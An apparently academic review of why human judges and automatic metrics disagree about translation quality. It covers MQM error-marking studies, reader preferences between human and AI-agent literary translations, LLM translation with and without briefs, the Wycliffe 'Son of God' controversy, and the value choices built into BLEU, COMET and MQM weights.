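The translators kept most of their own marks and found many errors they had missed, which suggests that careless markers mostly overlook errors and less often mark false ones. But they deleted about twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own. Different standards probably explain some of the extra deletions, though translators may also be reluctant to withdraw marks they recognise as their own.

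Riley and colleagues also tested whether revisers accept whatever errors are already marked. In one document for each language pair, they picked very short stretches of text at random where none of the three translators had found a problem, and labelled them as major errors. Revisers deleted most of these false errors but kept 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few revisers accounted for most of the errors kept. One English–German translator kept 79%, while the median was 13.5%. A reviser who accepts that many false errors will agree with almost any earlier judge, so agreement between two judges is poor evidence when one has seen the other's work.

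Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring agreement only between people who had not seen each other's marks. Their measure, pairwise ranking agreement, compares two judges' ratings of pairs of translations of the same text. The score is the share of pairs for which both judges rate A better, both rate B better or both call it a tie. Judges who guessed would score between a third and a half, unless ties were very common. In one comparison, revision raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English, removing about 8% of the disagreement, and from 0.57 to 0.66 for English–German, removing about 20%.

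Even that may overstate the effect of a second look, because one side of the comparison combined two people's work. Agreement rose by 0.01 to 0.04 when the only change was that one translator revised their own marks, and by 0.02 to 0.04 when a translator revised a colleague's marks. Seeing a colleague's marks may therefore help slightly more than looking at one's own again.

Judges agreed even less about where the errors were. Character F1 measures how much the characters marked by two judges overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, with half credit where they disagree about severity. It rose from 0.31 to 0.36 and from 0.32 to 0.39. This figure understates their agreement, because two judges can notice the same awkward sentence and underline different words in it.

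Other evidence also suggests that annotators miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares highly skilled translators with the annotators who work for WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual competition. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators found. Part of this difference arises because anyone who marks more text will overlap with more of other people's marks. A further group using WMT's method marked 52% of the errors that the skilled translators found, but the skilled translators marked only 65% of that group's errors, so each group made many marks that the other did not.

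### Judging translations side by side

If two systems make the same mistake in the same sentence, a careful judge should mark it in both translations. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that professional translators who saw one translation at a time marked such errors consistently only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw two translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Neither the translators' values nor the text's purpose had changed, so most of the earlier inconsistency must have been carelessness.

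Showing two translations together made translators far more consistent with themselves but only a little more consistent with each other. Song and colleagues measured agreement between translators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German, and Song and colleagues do not consider the gain significant for experts.

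These low figures come from a hard test, since the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, and under MQM's scoring one extra minor error makes a translation "worse". They had also collected the one-at-a-time marks a year before the others. Still, if carelessness were the main reason the translators disagreed about which version was better, removing so much of it should have made them agree more.

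In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of consistency directly. They took English texts and Japanese translations from WMT's 2025 competition and asked professional translators to mark errors and score each translation from 0 to 100. Judges saw some translations twice, so the researchers could compare a judge's two scores.

| Setting | Average gap between one judge's two scores | Average gap between two judges' scores |
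|---|---|---|
| Small trial, standard method | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Main trial, one translation on screen | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| Main trial, three translations on screen | 10.5 | 17.0 |

Two judges differed from each other one and a half to three times as much as one judge differed from herself. Twenty points is one grade on this scale, roughly the distance between "good" and "acceptable". Part of the gap may only be strictness, because a harsh judge can score every translation lower than a lenient one does and still rank them in the same order. Part may also reflect values, if one judge forgives stiff wording and another forgives small inaccuracies.

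The human translator's rank also changed with the number of translations on screen. Among ten translations, the professional's came fifth when judges saw one at a time and third when they saw three together. It was only a point behind third place in the first case, so the change may be due to chance. Still, experts' preferences can depend on how they are asked.

Professionals' preference for human work, which was clear in 2021, has weakened as systems have improved. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human reference translations ranked first in WMT's expert evaluations in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, across three language pairs, they ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth (one pair had two human versions). The share of reference segments in which experts found at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%, depending on the language pair.

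Rankings like these are more consistent than the individual judgments behind them. Song and colleagues found that all three of their methods ranked each pair of Chinese–English systems in the same order. But a consistent ranking doesn't show that the judges agree, since the same majority may outvote the same minority every time.

Iakivchuk, who works for the translation company Smartling, argues that much of the disagreement comes from competing standards for how serious an error is. This is plausible, since evaluators at Canada's Translation Bureau disagreed about how serious a wrong number was. But Iakivchuk's evidence is weak. Iakivchuk trained a language model on professional evaluations to label segments as having no error, a minor error or a major one, and ran it on other segments. A second model, trained on the segments the first had labelled correctly, scored 91% on other correctly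 labelled segments and 21% on mislabelled ones. A third, trained on the mislabelled segments, scored 15% on correctly labelled segments and 53% on other mislabelled ones.

Iakivchuk takes this as a sign that the human evaluators hold two incompatible standards, but the way he split the data would tend to produce the pattern anyway. On the segments the original model got wrong, the correct label is always one of the two it did not assign. A model that learned only to avoid the original's label, and picked between the other two at random, would be right about half the time, which is close to 53%. A better test would compare the same evaluators' labels over many texts to see whether some are consistently stricter about numbers and others about style.

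### Fifteen novels, two readers each

Most people read novels for enjoyment, not to look for errors as professional annotators do. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) hired 15 keen readers, who said they read between 12 and 120 books a year. The researchers used roughly the first 8,000 words of each of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with published English translations. They produced their own translations with AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which drafted, reviewed and revised the text.

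Each reader evaluated two novels, with two readers per novel. For each novel, they read one English version straight through, answered questions about it, then did the same with the other. One reader began with the human translation and the other with the machine translation. At least a day later, they compared the same two texts side by side, in passages of about 300 words, and highlighted good and poor phrases. Nobody told them which version was the machine translation.

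After reading both versions in full, readers chose the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%). With so few comparisons, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 80%, so the result is compatible with no preference. In the close comparisons, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772 (68%). This preference was statistically significant even after the researchers allowed for the choices coming from only 15 people and 15 books.

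Readers often gave reasons that an error count would miss. In a novel by Wiesław Myśliwski, the machine translation had "his legs refuse obedience", where the human translator had "when your legs won't do what they're told to". The reader understood the machine's phrase but found the human one much easier and more natural. Readers highlighted about 101 words in every thousand as poor in the machine versions, against 43 in the human versions. They were still moderately or very willing to read on in 54% of the machine readings, compared with 66% of the human ones. Both readers of *Hooked* clearly favoured the machine version, preferring it in 88% of the passage comparisons.

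Readers who saw both versions correctly identified the machine's in 17 of 30 cases, barely better than chance. Eight of their 20 high-confidence guesses were wrong. Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI, for instance that it overuses dashes or avoids swearing.

Readers also tended to prefer the version they believed to be human. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they thought their favourite was the human translator's, including all 11 in which it was the machine's. Belief may have shaped their preference, or they may have assumed that the better text had to be the human one. The order of the questions doesn't settle this, because readers gave their preference before their guess in the final questionnaire but had already guessed once after each reading. Researchers could test this by labelling the versions at random as human or machine and seeing whether preferences follow the labels.

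By contrast, three automatic quality metrics all gave the machine versions the better average score, although one of them, LiTransProQA, resembles a check that the AI agents had used while revising. On individual passages, the scores were weakly negatively correlated with the readers' choices. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, ranged from −0.08 to −0.32.

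These results concern English. In a small follow-up, five native speakers read machine and human translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five identified which translation was the machine's.

### What two readers a book can show

The two readers of each book chose the same version overall for only 6 of the 15 books. If each reader had independently favoured the human version 63% of the time, they would have matched on about eight. Ferstler and colleagues report an AC1 of −0.12, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 15 books, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as high as two thirds.

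The evidence about any single book is weaker. If nine in ten readers preferred the human version of a novel, two readers picked at random would still disagree 18% of the time. If readers were evenly divided, two picked at random would agree half the time. Whether two readers agree is therefore only weak evidence of what most readers of that book would choose.

The design also makes it hard to say why two readers differ. One read the human version first and the other read the machine's first, so a tendency to favour whichever text came first would show up as disagreement between them. Ferstler and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but 30 comparisons might not reveal a modest one. No one read both versions a second time, so nobody knows how many readers would have changed their minds.

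The passage comparisons are more informative because each pair of readers made many of them. The two readers chose the same version 64% of the time, for an AC1 of 0.36. Both usually preferred the human version, so they would often have matched by chance. Scott's pi, an older measure that makes more allowance for this, gives only about 0.17. When each reader called one version significantly better, they agreed on which one 80% of the time.

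Readers therefore seem to agree on when a passage goes badly wrong, but agree less on which whole translation they would rather keep reading. Ferstler and colleagues think readers disagree about how well an uneven text still works as literature. One reader may forgive clumsy sentences because others are vivid, while another may stop reading after a few clumsy ones.

### Assigning the disagreements

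Carelessness explains much of the disagreement about which errors a text contains. Translators find more errors when they look again, and they mark the same error more consistently when they can see it twice. This gives the absolutist some support, but agreement improves only a little under these conditions, and judges disagree with one another more than with their own earlier judgments.

The rest must come from unstated purposes, different values and whatever differences in skill remain among professionals. None of these studies can show how much each contributes, because none gave a brief to some judges and not to others. Riley's and Song's translators worked on news without a stated reader, so one may have had a newspaper in mind and another an analyst who only wanted the facts.

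WMT has begun to reduce this uncertainty. In its 2026 competition, translations come with instructions on properties such as the level of formality and whether to reproduce the style of the original, and ignoring these instructions counts as an error (WMT, 2026). That should prevent some disagreements over "tu" and "vous", but nobody can say how many without a comparison group of judges who lacked the instructions.

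The published judgments from that competition won't settle the matter either. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors, almost evenly divided between major and minor, but none is labeled by type, so researchers can't use them to check directly whether judges agree more about a missing "not" than about tone. Only about a fifth of the translated segments have marks from more than one round of judging, which also limits what researchers can learn about agreement.

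The disagreement among the novel readers is the most likely to reflect a difference in values, because they all had roughly the same purpose. They were reading fiction in English for pleasure, and knowing more about the Polish or Japanese would not have told them whether to put up with clumsy sentences for the sake of vivid ones. But some may have read mainly for plot and others for style, and a fuller brief could have specified which to read for. To show that their values differ, researchers would have to give that brief to two readers who disagreed and have them read both versions again in the opposite order. If each still preferred the same version as before, carelessness and unstated purposes would be much less likely to explain the disagreement.

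## Whether stating the purpose settles the disagreement

If the quality of a translation depends on its purpose, translators who have a brief should produce better translations, and judges who have one should agree more often. Researchers have tested the first prediction by having language models translate the same text with and without a brief. There is much less evidence on the second. People have also sometimes agreed on the broad purpose of a translation and still disagreed about its wording.

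### Translating with and without a brief

Merx and colleagues started with 504 English items from a collection that records each item's source, such as a chat or a fairy tale. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, used these records to draft an instruction about audience, tone and purpose, and a person corrected the draft. Several other models translated each item into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without the instruction.

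Gemini then gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100. The meaning score measured how much of the source's meaning the translation preserved, and the fit score (which Merx and colleagues call "adaptedness") measured how well the translation suited the instruction. Gemini's prompt always included the instruction but did not indicate whether the translating model had received it.

Instructions raised the average fit score of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 82.6 to 91.7 and its meaning score from 88.1 to 90.1. The gain in fit was 16.5 points for conversation and 14.8 for social media comments, but only 2.5 for how-to texts. In a second collection, instructions barely changed the fit of news translations, with effects between −1.1 and +2.2 points in three languages.

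Merx and colleagues suspect that models write in the formal style of their training text unless told otherwise, which works for news but not for casual chat. They tested this on a separate set of casual chats. Without instructions, Gemma used formal French in 66% of the outputs whose formality they could determine, and formal Dutch in none. Across seven languages, the more often Gemma was formal in these chats, the less well its uninstructed translations of social media posts suited their purpose (a correlation of −0.96). They found no such link for news. Seven languages is a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if their explanation is right.

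People also scored some of the translations. One native speaker of each language rated 160 of them for meaning and for fit. The two scores usually rose and fell together, but they differed by more than 20 points on 12% of items overall and 21.4% of those from conversation. One Khmer translation scored 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, and the rater commented, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh."

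Part of the gain in fit follows from the definition, because the judge scores fit against the same instruction that the translating model received. A model told to sound casual ought to do better on a test of sounding casual. The result does show that models can follow a brief, which was not guaranteed. When the smallest Gemma model received instructions, its share of outright failures in Javanese, mostly output in the wrong language, rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. But nobody asked the intended readers, such as two friends writing to each other in French, which translation they would rather receive.

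The meaning score seems to be a more independent test, since a translation can preserve its source's meaning regardless of the instruction. Merx and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring for French and Khmer, hiding either the instruction or the source from the judge.

| Score | What the judge saw | Effect of instructions, French | Effect of instructions, Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Source and instruction | +2.4 | +1.2 |
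| Meaning | Source only | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Fit | Source and instruction | +9.3 | +7.9 |
| Fit | Instruction only | +12.7 | +7.2 |

The gain in meaning turned into a loss when the judge could not see the instruction. The translation of "I am glad that you agree" as "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" shows how this can happen. A judge who knows that the speaker is being sarcastic can accept "finalement" as part of the message, while a judge who doesn't know this will probably call it an addition. Merx and colleagues warn that a judge without the instruction may know too little, and that they have no human ratings made under the same conditions. Still, a brief can evidently change judgments of accuracy as well as tone.

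An absolutist can accept most of this. The instruction for that message supplies facts about the source, such as its sarcasm, that any careful translator would want, whatever the translation was for. Merx and colleagues also tried giving Gemma only the situation ("This is a conversation between two female friends") or only directions about style ("Use casual, colloquial language"). In French, the situation alone produced 69% of the full instruction's gain in fit, and the directions alone produced 67%. In Javanese, the figures were 42% and 79%, perhaps because Gemma has learned less about how Javanese speakers talk to their friends.

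A larger model, Gemma 4, could write its own brief from the surrounding English paragraph, and that brief produced 80% of the gain that the original instructions did. Much of what the model needed was therefore already in the English. But the model could not have learned from the paragraph whether the French was for a subtitle or a court, and the absolute and purpose-relative answers differ on whether that matters. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to keep the source and its setting fixed, change only the translation's use, and see whether good judges change their minds about which translation is better.

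A brief also relies on the reader's culture to fill in what it leaves out. In one test, Merx and colleagues described a public discussion forum where two people have just met, expecting this to call for formal language. Gemma used formal language in 89.8% of the scorable Hindi translations and 72.3% of the Japanese, but only 7.4% of the German. Merx and colleagues concluded that the model was right and their expectation was wrong, because Germans address strangers online informally. When they replaced the forum with a professional conference, the model mostly used formal language in all eight languages tested.

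### The investors' version

Kayano and Sugawara tested a translation brief on statements of corporate philosophy that companies had already paid to have translated. The statements came from the reports of 33 Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They compared each official English version with four machine versions: Google Translate, ChatGPT with a minimal prompt, ChatGPT with the brief, and ChatGPT revising Google's output with the brief. The brief covered the source, the purpose (such as appealing to global investors), the audience and the tone.

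Two bilingual experts and eighteen native English speakers all had the specification. The experts marked errors in the translations, with a style error counting about twice as much as an accuracy error. The English speakers, nearly all with degrees in subjects such as accounting or finance, ranked the translations by appeal without seeing the Japanese. The experts' error scores were worst for the official translations and best for ChatGPT's revisions of Google's output. The English speakers most often ranked those revisions first and the official translations last.

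The judges marked the official translations against a specification that the translators had never seen, because Kayano and Sugawara wrote it for their experiment. When they asked the companies how they had produced the English, 20 replied, and 15 of these had used only human translators. The replies they report describe the method but not the instructions the translators were given.

A translation's purpose could matter for a text like the airline ANA's. The official version keeps the Japanese phrase "waku waku" and explains it as the joy of discovering the unknown. ChatGPT, following the specification, wrote "Excitement is the energy that moves people." An airline might want foreign investors to remember a Japanese phrase, and a translator with that aim would be right to keep it. But the official version of the passage has a grammatical mistake, which no plausible brief would excuse. Kayano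 and Sugawara themselves suggest that the official versions' low ratings may be due more to the translators' skill than to a missing specification.

Comparing ChatGPT with and without a specification is more informative. One expert's weighted error score fell from 1.04 to 0.70 with the specification, while the other's barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.29. Readers slightly preferred the version with the specification. They preferred ChatGPT without a specification to the official translation by about the same margin, so the specification explains at most part of why readers liked the official versions less. The revised Google output did best, but there was no revision without a specification to compare it with.

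### Whether the judges came together

Neither experiment can show whether a brief makes judges agree. Merx and colleagues had only one human judge per language. Kayano and Sugawara report a correlation of 0.985 between their two experts, but it compares the experts' average scores for the five types of translation. Two people can agree that Google's output is worse than ChatGPT's on average and still mark quite different sentences. Even a single expert sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation and let it pass in another. Only two of the 24 experts recruited finished the task, so no other experts' marks were available for comparison.

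Both experts also had the specification throughout, so we can't tell whether it caused their agreement. Kayano and Sugawara cite earlier work in which clear criteria and more context improved agreement between judges, which makes the prediction plausible. But criteria and context can help in ways unrelated to purpose, such as by telling judges what to count as an error or who "she" refers to.

In Merx's experiment, the judge program scored the instructed translations higher for meaning when it was given the instruction than when it was not. This is only indirect evidence about people, but if they respond the same way, two judges with different readers in mind should disagree less once they see the same brief. They would still have to agree on what the brief requires.

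### When duties conflict

A client can state the purpose and audience clearly and still leave the translator with two duties that cannot both be met. Asscher and colleagues built the ETHICA-MT benchmark, a set of test cases in six languages, around scenarios where approaches to ethics from translation studies conflict. They examined which approach language models favour by default, and whether the models can follow a stated approach at the expense of the others.

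By default, the models mostly favoured "faithful representation" of the source. They varied in how well they could follow a different approach when told to.

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar default. The researchers asked models for a "semantic" translation, which stays close to the source, and a "communicative" one, which puts the reader first. Most models' default translations were more like their semantic translations than their communicative ones. Asking for a communicative translation had mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's average naturalness score rose from 4.68 to 4.83, while its fidelity score fell slightly. DeepSeek-V3.2's fidelity score fell by 0.35 points, and its naturalness score also fell slightly.

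Someone who pastes in a text without a brief will therefore usually get a translation that puts the source first. That suits a reader who wants to know how a newspaper columnist talks, but it serves a patient with a hospital letter less well.

Even a model that followed every stated approach perfectly would need someone to choose the approach. Naming the approach may not be enough either. Carpuat and colleagues point out that the right decision can vary with the text and the situation, whichever ethical framework translators follow. This may be one reason Asscher and colleagues found the models' ethical stances hard to evaluate, whether automatically or by hand. To judge whether a model has put communication first, an evaluator must decide what communication required in that case, and evaluators may disagree.

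Carpuat and colleagues also raise the possibility of using regional ethical frameworks for machine translation instead of a single universal one. This might work for a leaflet that stays within one country. But a translation between Hebrew and English has readers and subjects in more than one region, so somebody would still have to choose whose framework applies.

### "Son of God" for Muslim readers

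Evangelical Bible translators working with Muslim communities had a nearly agreed brief but still disagreed over the words for "father" and "son". The Qur'an says that God begets no son, and many Muslims take the Christian phrase "Son of God" to imply that God had sexual relations, so some translators looked for other words. In an online petition described by The Christian Post, Biblical Missiology, a network of missionaries, linguists, theologians and pastors, alleged that certain Arabic and Bengali translations had replaced "Son of God" with "Messiah of God" and "God the Father" with "guardian".

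The petition targeted Wycliffe Bible Translators, which partners with SIL International. According to Christianity Today's *Will New Guidelines Solve Wycliffe’s Two-Year Bible Translation Controversy?* (2013), the dispute began in 2011 and halted seven translation projects, and at least two denominations threatened to boycott Wycliffe, including the Assemblies of God, which has three million members. Others thought the critics were too rigid. Scott Horrell, a professor at Dallas Theological Seminary, told the magazine that languages vary so much that an either-or position "seems extreme", though he had not yet found any earlier Bible for Muslims that altered the literal phrase.

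Both sides wanted Muslim readers to understand who Jesus is according to the New Testament. SIL's guidelines required translators to preserve his divinity and convey his relationship to the Father as that of a son, while avoiding, as far as possible, any suggestion of sexual activity by God. A team should first try the literal phrase with explanatory notes and test it on local readers. It could then try a phrase that was clearly about family but not literal, such as "God's one-and-only". It could consider something less literal only if nothing else worked, and had to give the literal form in the notes.

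Wycliffe and SIL asked the World Evangelical Alliance to arrange an independent review. Twelve scholars with no working relationship to either organisation, some from Muslim-majority countries, spent several months on it. In their report to the World Evangelical Alliance (2013), they recommended that translators always use the most directly equivalent family words for God the Father and the Son of God. Where these words might mislead, translators could add to them, for example by writing "heavenly Father" or "eternal Son", and could explain them in notes, but could not replace them.

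Some of the panel's reasons are claims about readers that can be tested. The panel argued that most Muslims already know that Christians call Jesus the Son of God, so a Bible without the phrase might confirm the common belief that Christians have altered their scriptures. Researchers could show Muslim readers both versions and ask for their reactions. The panel wanted such testing, with local experts helping to design it and safeguards against questions that favour the researchers' or donors' views.

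Other reasons concern what matters most. Some languages have a word for a "social son", a favourite whom a man treats as his son although he did not father him. Applied to Jesus, the word suggests less strongly that God had sexual relations, but it may also suggest that Jesus was only a specially favoured believer. The panel judged this second misunderstanding "far graver and harder to correct" than the first. Researchers could find out which mistake is harder to correct by teaching readers who have made each one, but this would not show which is graver.

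To see why, suppose that 100 readers try each word, with these invented results:

| Word for "son" | Readers who think God had sexual relations | Readers who think Jesus was only a favoured believer |
|---|---|---|
| Son by birth | 30 | 5 |
| Social son | 5 | 30 |

Two translators could accept every number in this table, share the aim of helping readers understand who Jesus is, and still choose different words. Rechecking the data or restating the purpose would not settle their disagreement, so it is a disagreement about values.

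The panel's members believe that Jesus is the eternal Son of God, and that obscuring this is worse than leaving readers with a crude idea they can later correct. They would hardly call that ranking a matter of taste. If they are right, one misunderstanding may in fact be worse than the other, but that would be a theological fact, which nobody can discover by comparing the Greek with the translation.

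Somebody could settle the choice by adding an instruction to the brief to risk the sexual misreading rather than risk making Jesus a mere believer. Translators could then agree on the word, and a judge could check whether they had followed the instruction. But anyone who disagreed with the panel about the word would also disagree with the instruction. A client can always add values to a brief until it determines every choice. If all of those values count as "purpose", then purpose trivially settles what a good translation is, and the dispute is now about what the brief should say.

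SIL's guidelines allowed separate translations for separate audiences where two communities share a language, and told teams to consider the "project skopos". The panel endorsed both points and asked SIL to explain how translations mainly for local believers should differ from those mainly for unbelievers, but it did not exempt either kind from its rule on family words. It also asked translators to consider "overhearers", such as existing local churches and speakers of closely related languages, who will come across a translation made for someone else.

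Donors and scholars also have a stake in the wording. The panel told Wycliffe and SIL to write guidelines for negotiating among all these groups. Nord's principle of loyalty would rule out deceiving any of them, but it would not determine whose wishes should prevail.

The panel did allow translators to retell the life of Jesus in forms familiar to Muslims, such as stories of the prophets, and to describe God and Jesus there in more general terms. But nobody was to present the result as a translation of the Bible or call it "Injil", the Arabic word for the Gospel. A team could therefore postpone the difficult words until readers showed more interest, as long as it gave up the name. The name may have been a large part of some critics' concern, since people trust a Bible in a way they don't trust a book of stories.

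*Message Received* (Belz, 2013) reported that Wycliffe pledged to comply, but people then had to work out what complying meant. The panel had said "always", but had added that where a language has several words for "son", translators should choose the most suitable. It later clarified that the two sentences were one inseparable recommendation. According to World Evangelical Alliance's *Bible Translation Review*, an oversight group formed in 2014 and gave feedback on more technical guidelines in January 2015. Christian Today's *It's (Sometimes) OK Not To Say God Was Jesus' 'Father'* took the panel to mean that a literal word for "son" might not always be appropriate or possible, but that the translation had to convey the idea of sonship. The oversight group's chair, Scott Moreau, who had sat on the original panel, said that the new procedures helped translators comply "when applied appropriately".

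## What automatic quality scores reward

The two sides in the "Son of God" dispute knew what they disagreed about. A developer who trains a translation system on an automatic score takes sides on similar questions, often without noticing, because the choices are built into a formula or thousands of old ratings.

### Counting shared words

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002, and it was the field's usual score for many years. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the translation's word runs that also appear in a reference translation. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. A penalty keeps very short translations from scoring well.

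Suppose the reference for "I am glad that you agree" is "Je suis content que vous soyez d'accord". If we count "d'accord" as one word, two other translations score as follows:

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Je suis content que tu sois d'accord" (glad, to a friend) | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.43 |
| "Je suis désolé que vous soyez d'accord" (sorry) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.49 |

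The second translation gets the speaker's feelings backwards but still scores higher, because the first translation's "tu" changes the verb as well as the pronoun. BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, where such accidents partly cancel out. BLEU can also use several references, and the first translation would get a perfect score if a second reference contained "tu sois". But developers usually have only one reference, and its translator's habits don't cancel out. If that translator writes "vous" throughout, a system that writes "tu" to friends loses points in every chat.

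Gehrmann describes how researchers added hand-written penalties and mixed in ordinary training on human text to stop systems trained on word overlap from writing clumsy text that scored well. The problem shrank considerably once researchers had metrics that compared meanings instead of words.

### Learning from people's ratings

COMET and MetricX are metrics of this newer kind. Each starts from a language model that has already learned from text in many languages. Developers give it a source text, a translation and sometimes a reference, and train it to predict the score that a person gave the translation. If M is the metric's score and h is the person's, training reduces the average of

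(M − h)²

A metric can learn from enough examples that replacing "content" with "désolé" matters far more than replacing "vous" with "tu". Some versions, such as CometKiwi, need no reference translation. Researchers call these quality estimation models, and they are convenient for training because they can score a translation of any text.

The ratings come mainly from WMT's competitions, where for years the judges had no brief. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites earlier studies in which agreement between WMT's expert annotators was typically 0.2 to 0.45, measured by Kendall's tau. When raters disagree, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their scores, even if none of them would have given that score.

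Tan and Monz treat the disagreement as noise. They trained a metric to predict which of two translations people had rated higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra margin for large differences in rating. The metric ordered pairs of translation systems the same way as human judges about three percentage points more often than a COMET model of the same size. That is a real gain if the raters were careless, but the metric still learns from a mixture of purposes if they had different readers in mind.

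### One major error or six minor ones

Many of the ratings are MQM scores, so a metric trained on them also learns MQM's weights. The version that WMT has used deducts 5 points for a major error and usually 1 point for a minor error. Other versions deduct 10 for a major error.

Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B has six minor ones. The lower total wins:

| | Major error costs 5 | Major error costs 10 |
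|---|---|---|
| A: one major error | 5 | 10 |
| B: six minor errors | 6 | 6 |
| Better translation | A | B |

Two evaluators could find the same errors, agree on how serious each one is and still disagree about which translation is better, and comparing the texts again would not resolve their disagreement.

Freitag and colleagues, whose study of experts and crowd workers brought MQM into the field, tried weights for major errors from 1 to 10. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible reason for ranking systems, but it doesn't show how much an error harms a reader.

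How much translation errors harm readers is partly a matter of fact. For a medicine leaflet, researchers could count how many patients take the wrong dose because of one major error, and how many stop reading because of six clumsy phrases. A health service that wants patients to take the right dose might well find that even a weight of 10 for a major error is too low. In a novel, the major error might send a character over the wrong bridge, while the minor ones leave six stiff sentences on a page. Some readers would overlook the wrong bridge but stop reading because of the stiff sentences. MQM's designers expected evaluators to judge severity by the job, but a trained metric applies whatever weights were used to produce its training ratings.

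Adding up errors is also a choice, because it implies that enough minor errors always outweigh a major one. Canada's Translation Bureau rejected that assumption in its old grading rules, which would have ranked B above A.

### Fluency against faithfulness

Even the best metrics may reward one virtue more than another. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) compares two automatic measures on 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. Each novel had English translations by humans, Google Translate, and a small TranslateGemma model.

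To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its grammatical category and trained a program to tell translated English from original English by novelists writing between 1800 and 1930. A paragraph counted as fluent if the program labeled it original English. The program classified 76% of paragraphs correctly. They measured faithfulness with CometKiwi.

More fluent paragraphs tended to have slightly lower CometKiwi scores. After Griebel and Underwood controlled for paragraph length, the correlation was −0.083 overall, −0.078 for human translations and −0.051 for Google Translate. For TranslateGemma it was slightly positive, at 0.013. Even at −0.083, a paragraph's rank on one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in its rank on the other.

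Griebel and Underwood offer two explanations. Translators may give up some meaning to write natural English, as Schleiermacher and Venuti would expect. Or CometKiwi may score wording higher when it follows the structure of the source, in which case a natural sentence would score lower even if it kept all the meaning.

To check CometKiwi, they had TranslateGemma's English translated back into the original language and found that CometKiwi's scores rose with the similarity between the result and the original. This doesn't show whether CometKiwi rewards preserved meaning or literal wording, because back-translation also favours literal wording, as the survey researchers found with their questionnaires. A better test would be to ask bilingual readers whether the paragraphs that scored high on fluency and low on CometKiwi had lost any meaning.

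The fluency measure is also biased, because its model of good English is at least a century old. More than a quarter of the human translations scored above 0.5 for fluency, compared with 15% of TranslateGemma's. Some of that gap may reflect the human translators' old-fashioned English rather than unnatural English from the machine.

Researchers also pass such biases on when they choose between metrics. WMT tests metrics by comparing their scores with those of human judges. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) reports that this test favours metrics that weight accuracy more heavily than fluency, including a large version of CometKiwi. The study added artificial translation systems to make the test more balanced, and found that a metric does better when its bias matches the test's. Developers who keep the metrics that score best therefore keep the test's bias too. Even with a balanced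 test, somebody has to decide how much accuracy is worth how much fluency.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *M2PO* that CometKiwi and a similar metric often gave high scores to fluent translations that had left out or invented part of the content. This looks like the opposite bias, but both findings could be true, because a metric can reward following the source's sentence structure and still miss a dropped clause.

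Their remedy is to multiply the CometKiwi score by a number that depends on how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. The multiplier is 1.0 for a full match, then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 as less of the meaning is preserved. Suppose a graceful translation with a small omission scores 90 and a wooden but complete one scores 65. Multiplying by 0.7 lowers the graceful one to 63, so the wooden one ranks higher. If they had chosen 0.8 instead, the graceful one would have scored 72 and ranked higher.

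### Scores for culture and for free translation

Some researchers have tried to score what ordinary metrics leave out. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, a language model rates translated passages from novels from 1 to 7 on five criteria, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the five ratings. The paper credits the criteria to different theorists, including functional equivalence to Nida and cultural adaptation to Venuti.

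The researchers' example of good cultural adaptation might surprise Venuti. It uses a Chinese saying about a famous warlord, roughly "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives". Their better translation, "Well, speak of the devil", removes the warlord and has the kind of fluency that Venuti attacked. Their worse translation, "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives", is bad English anyway, so the example leaves out the option Venuti would probably have liked, a readable sentence that keeps Cao Cao.

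Averaging the criteria doesn't settle the dispute between the theorists. The researchers scored GPT-4o's reader-first ("communicative") and source-first ("semantic") translations separately:

| Criterion | Communicative | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | 5.02 | 5.16 |
| Cultural adaptation | 5.19 | 5.24 |
| Functional equivalence | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| Fidelity | 4.94 | 5.18 |
| Naturalness | 4.94 | 4.52 |
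| Plain average | 5.03 | 5.03 |

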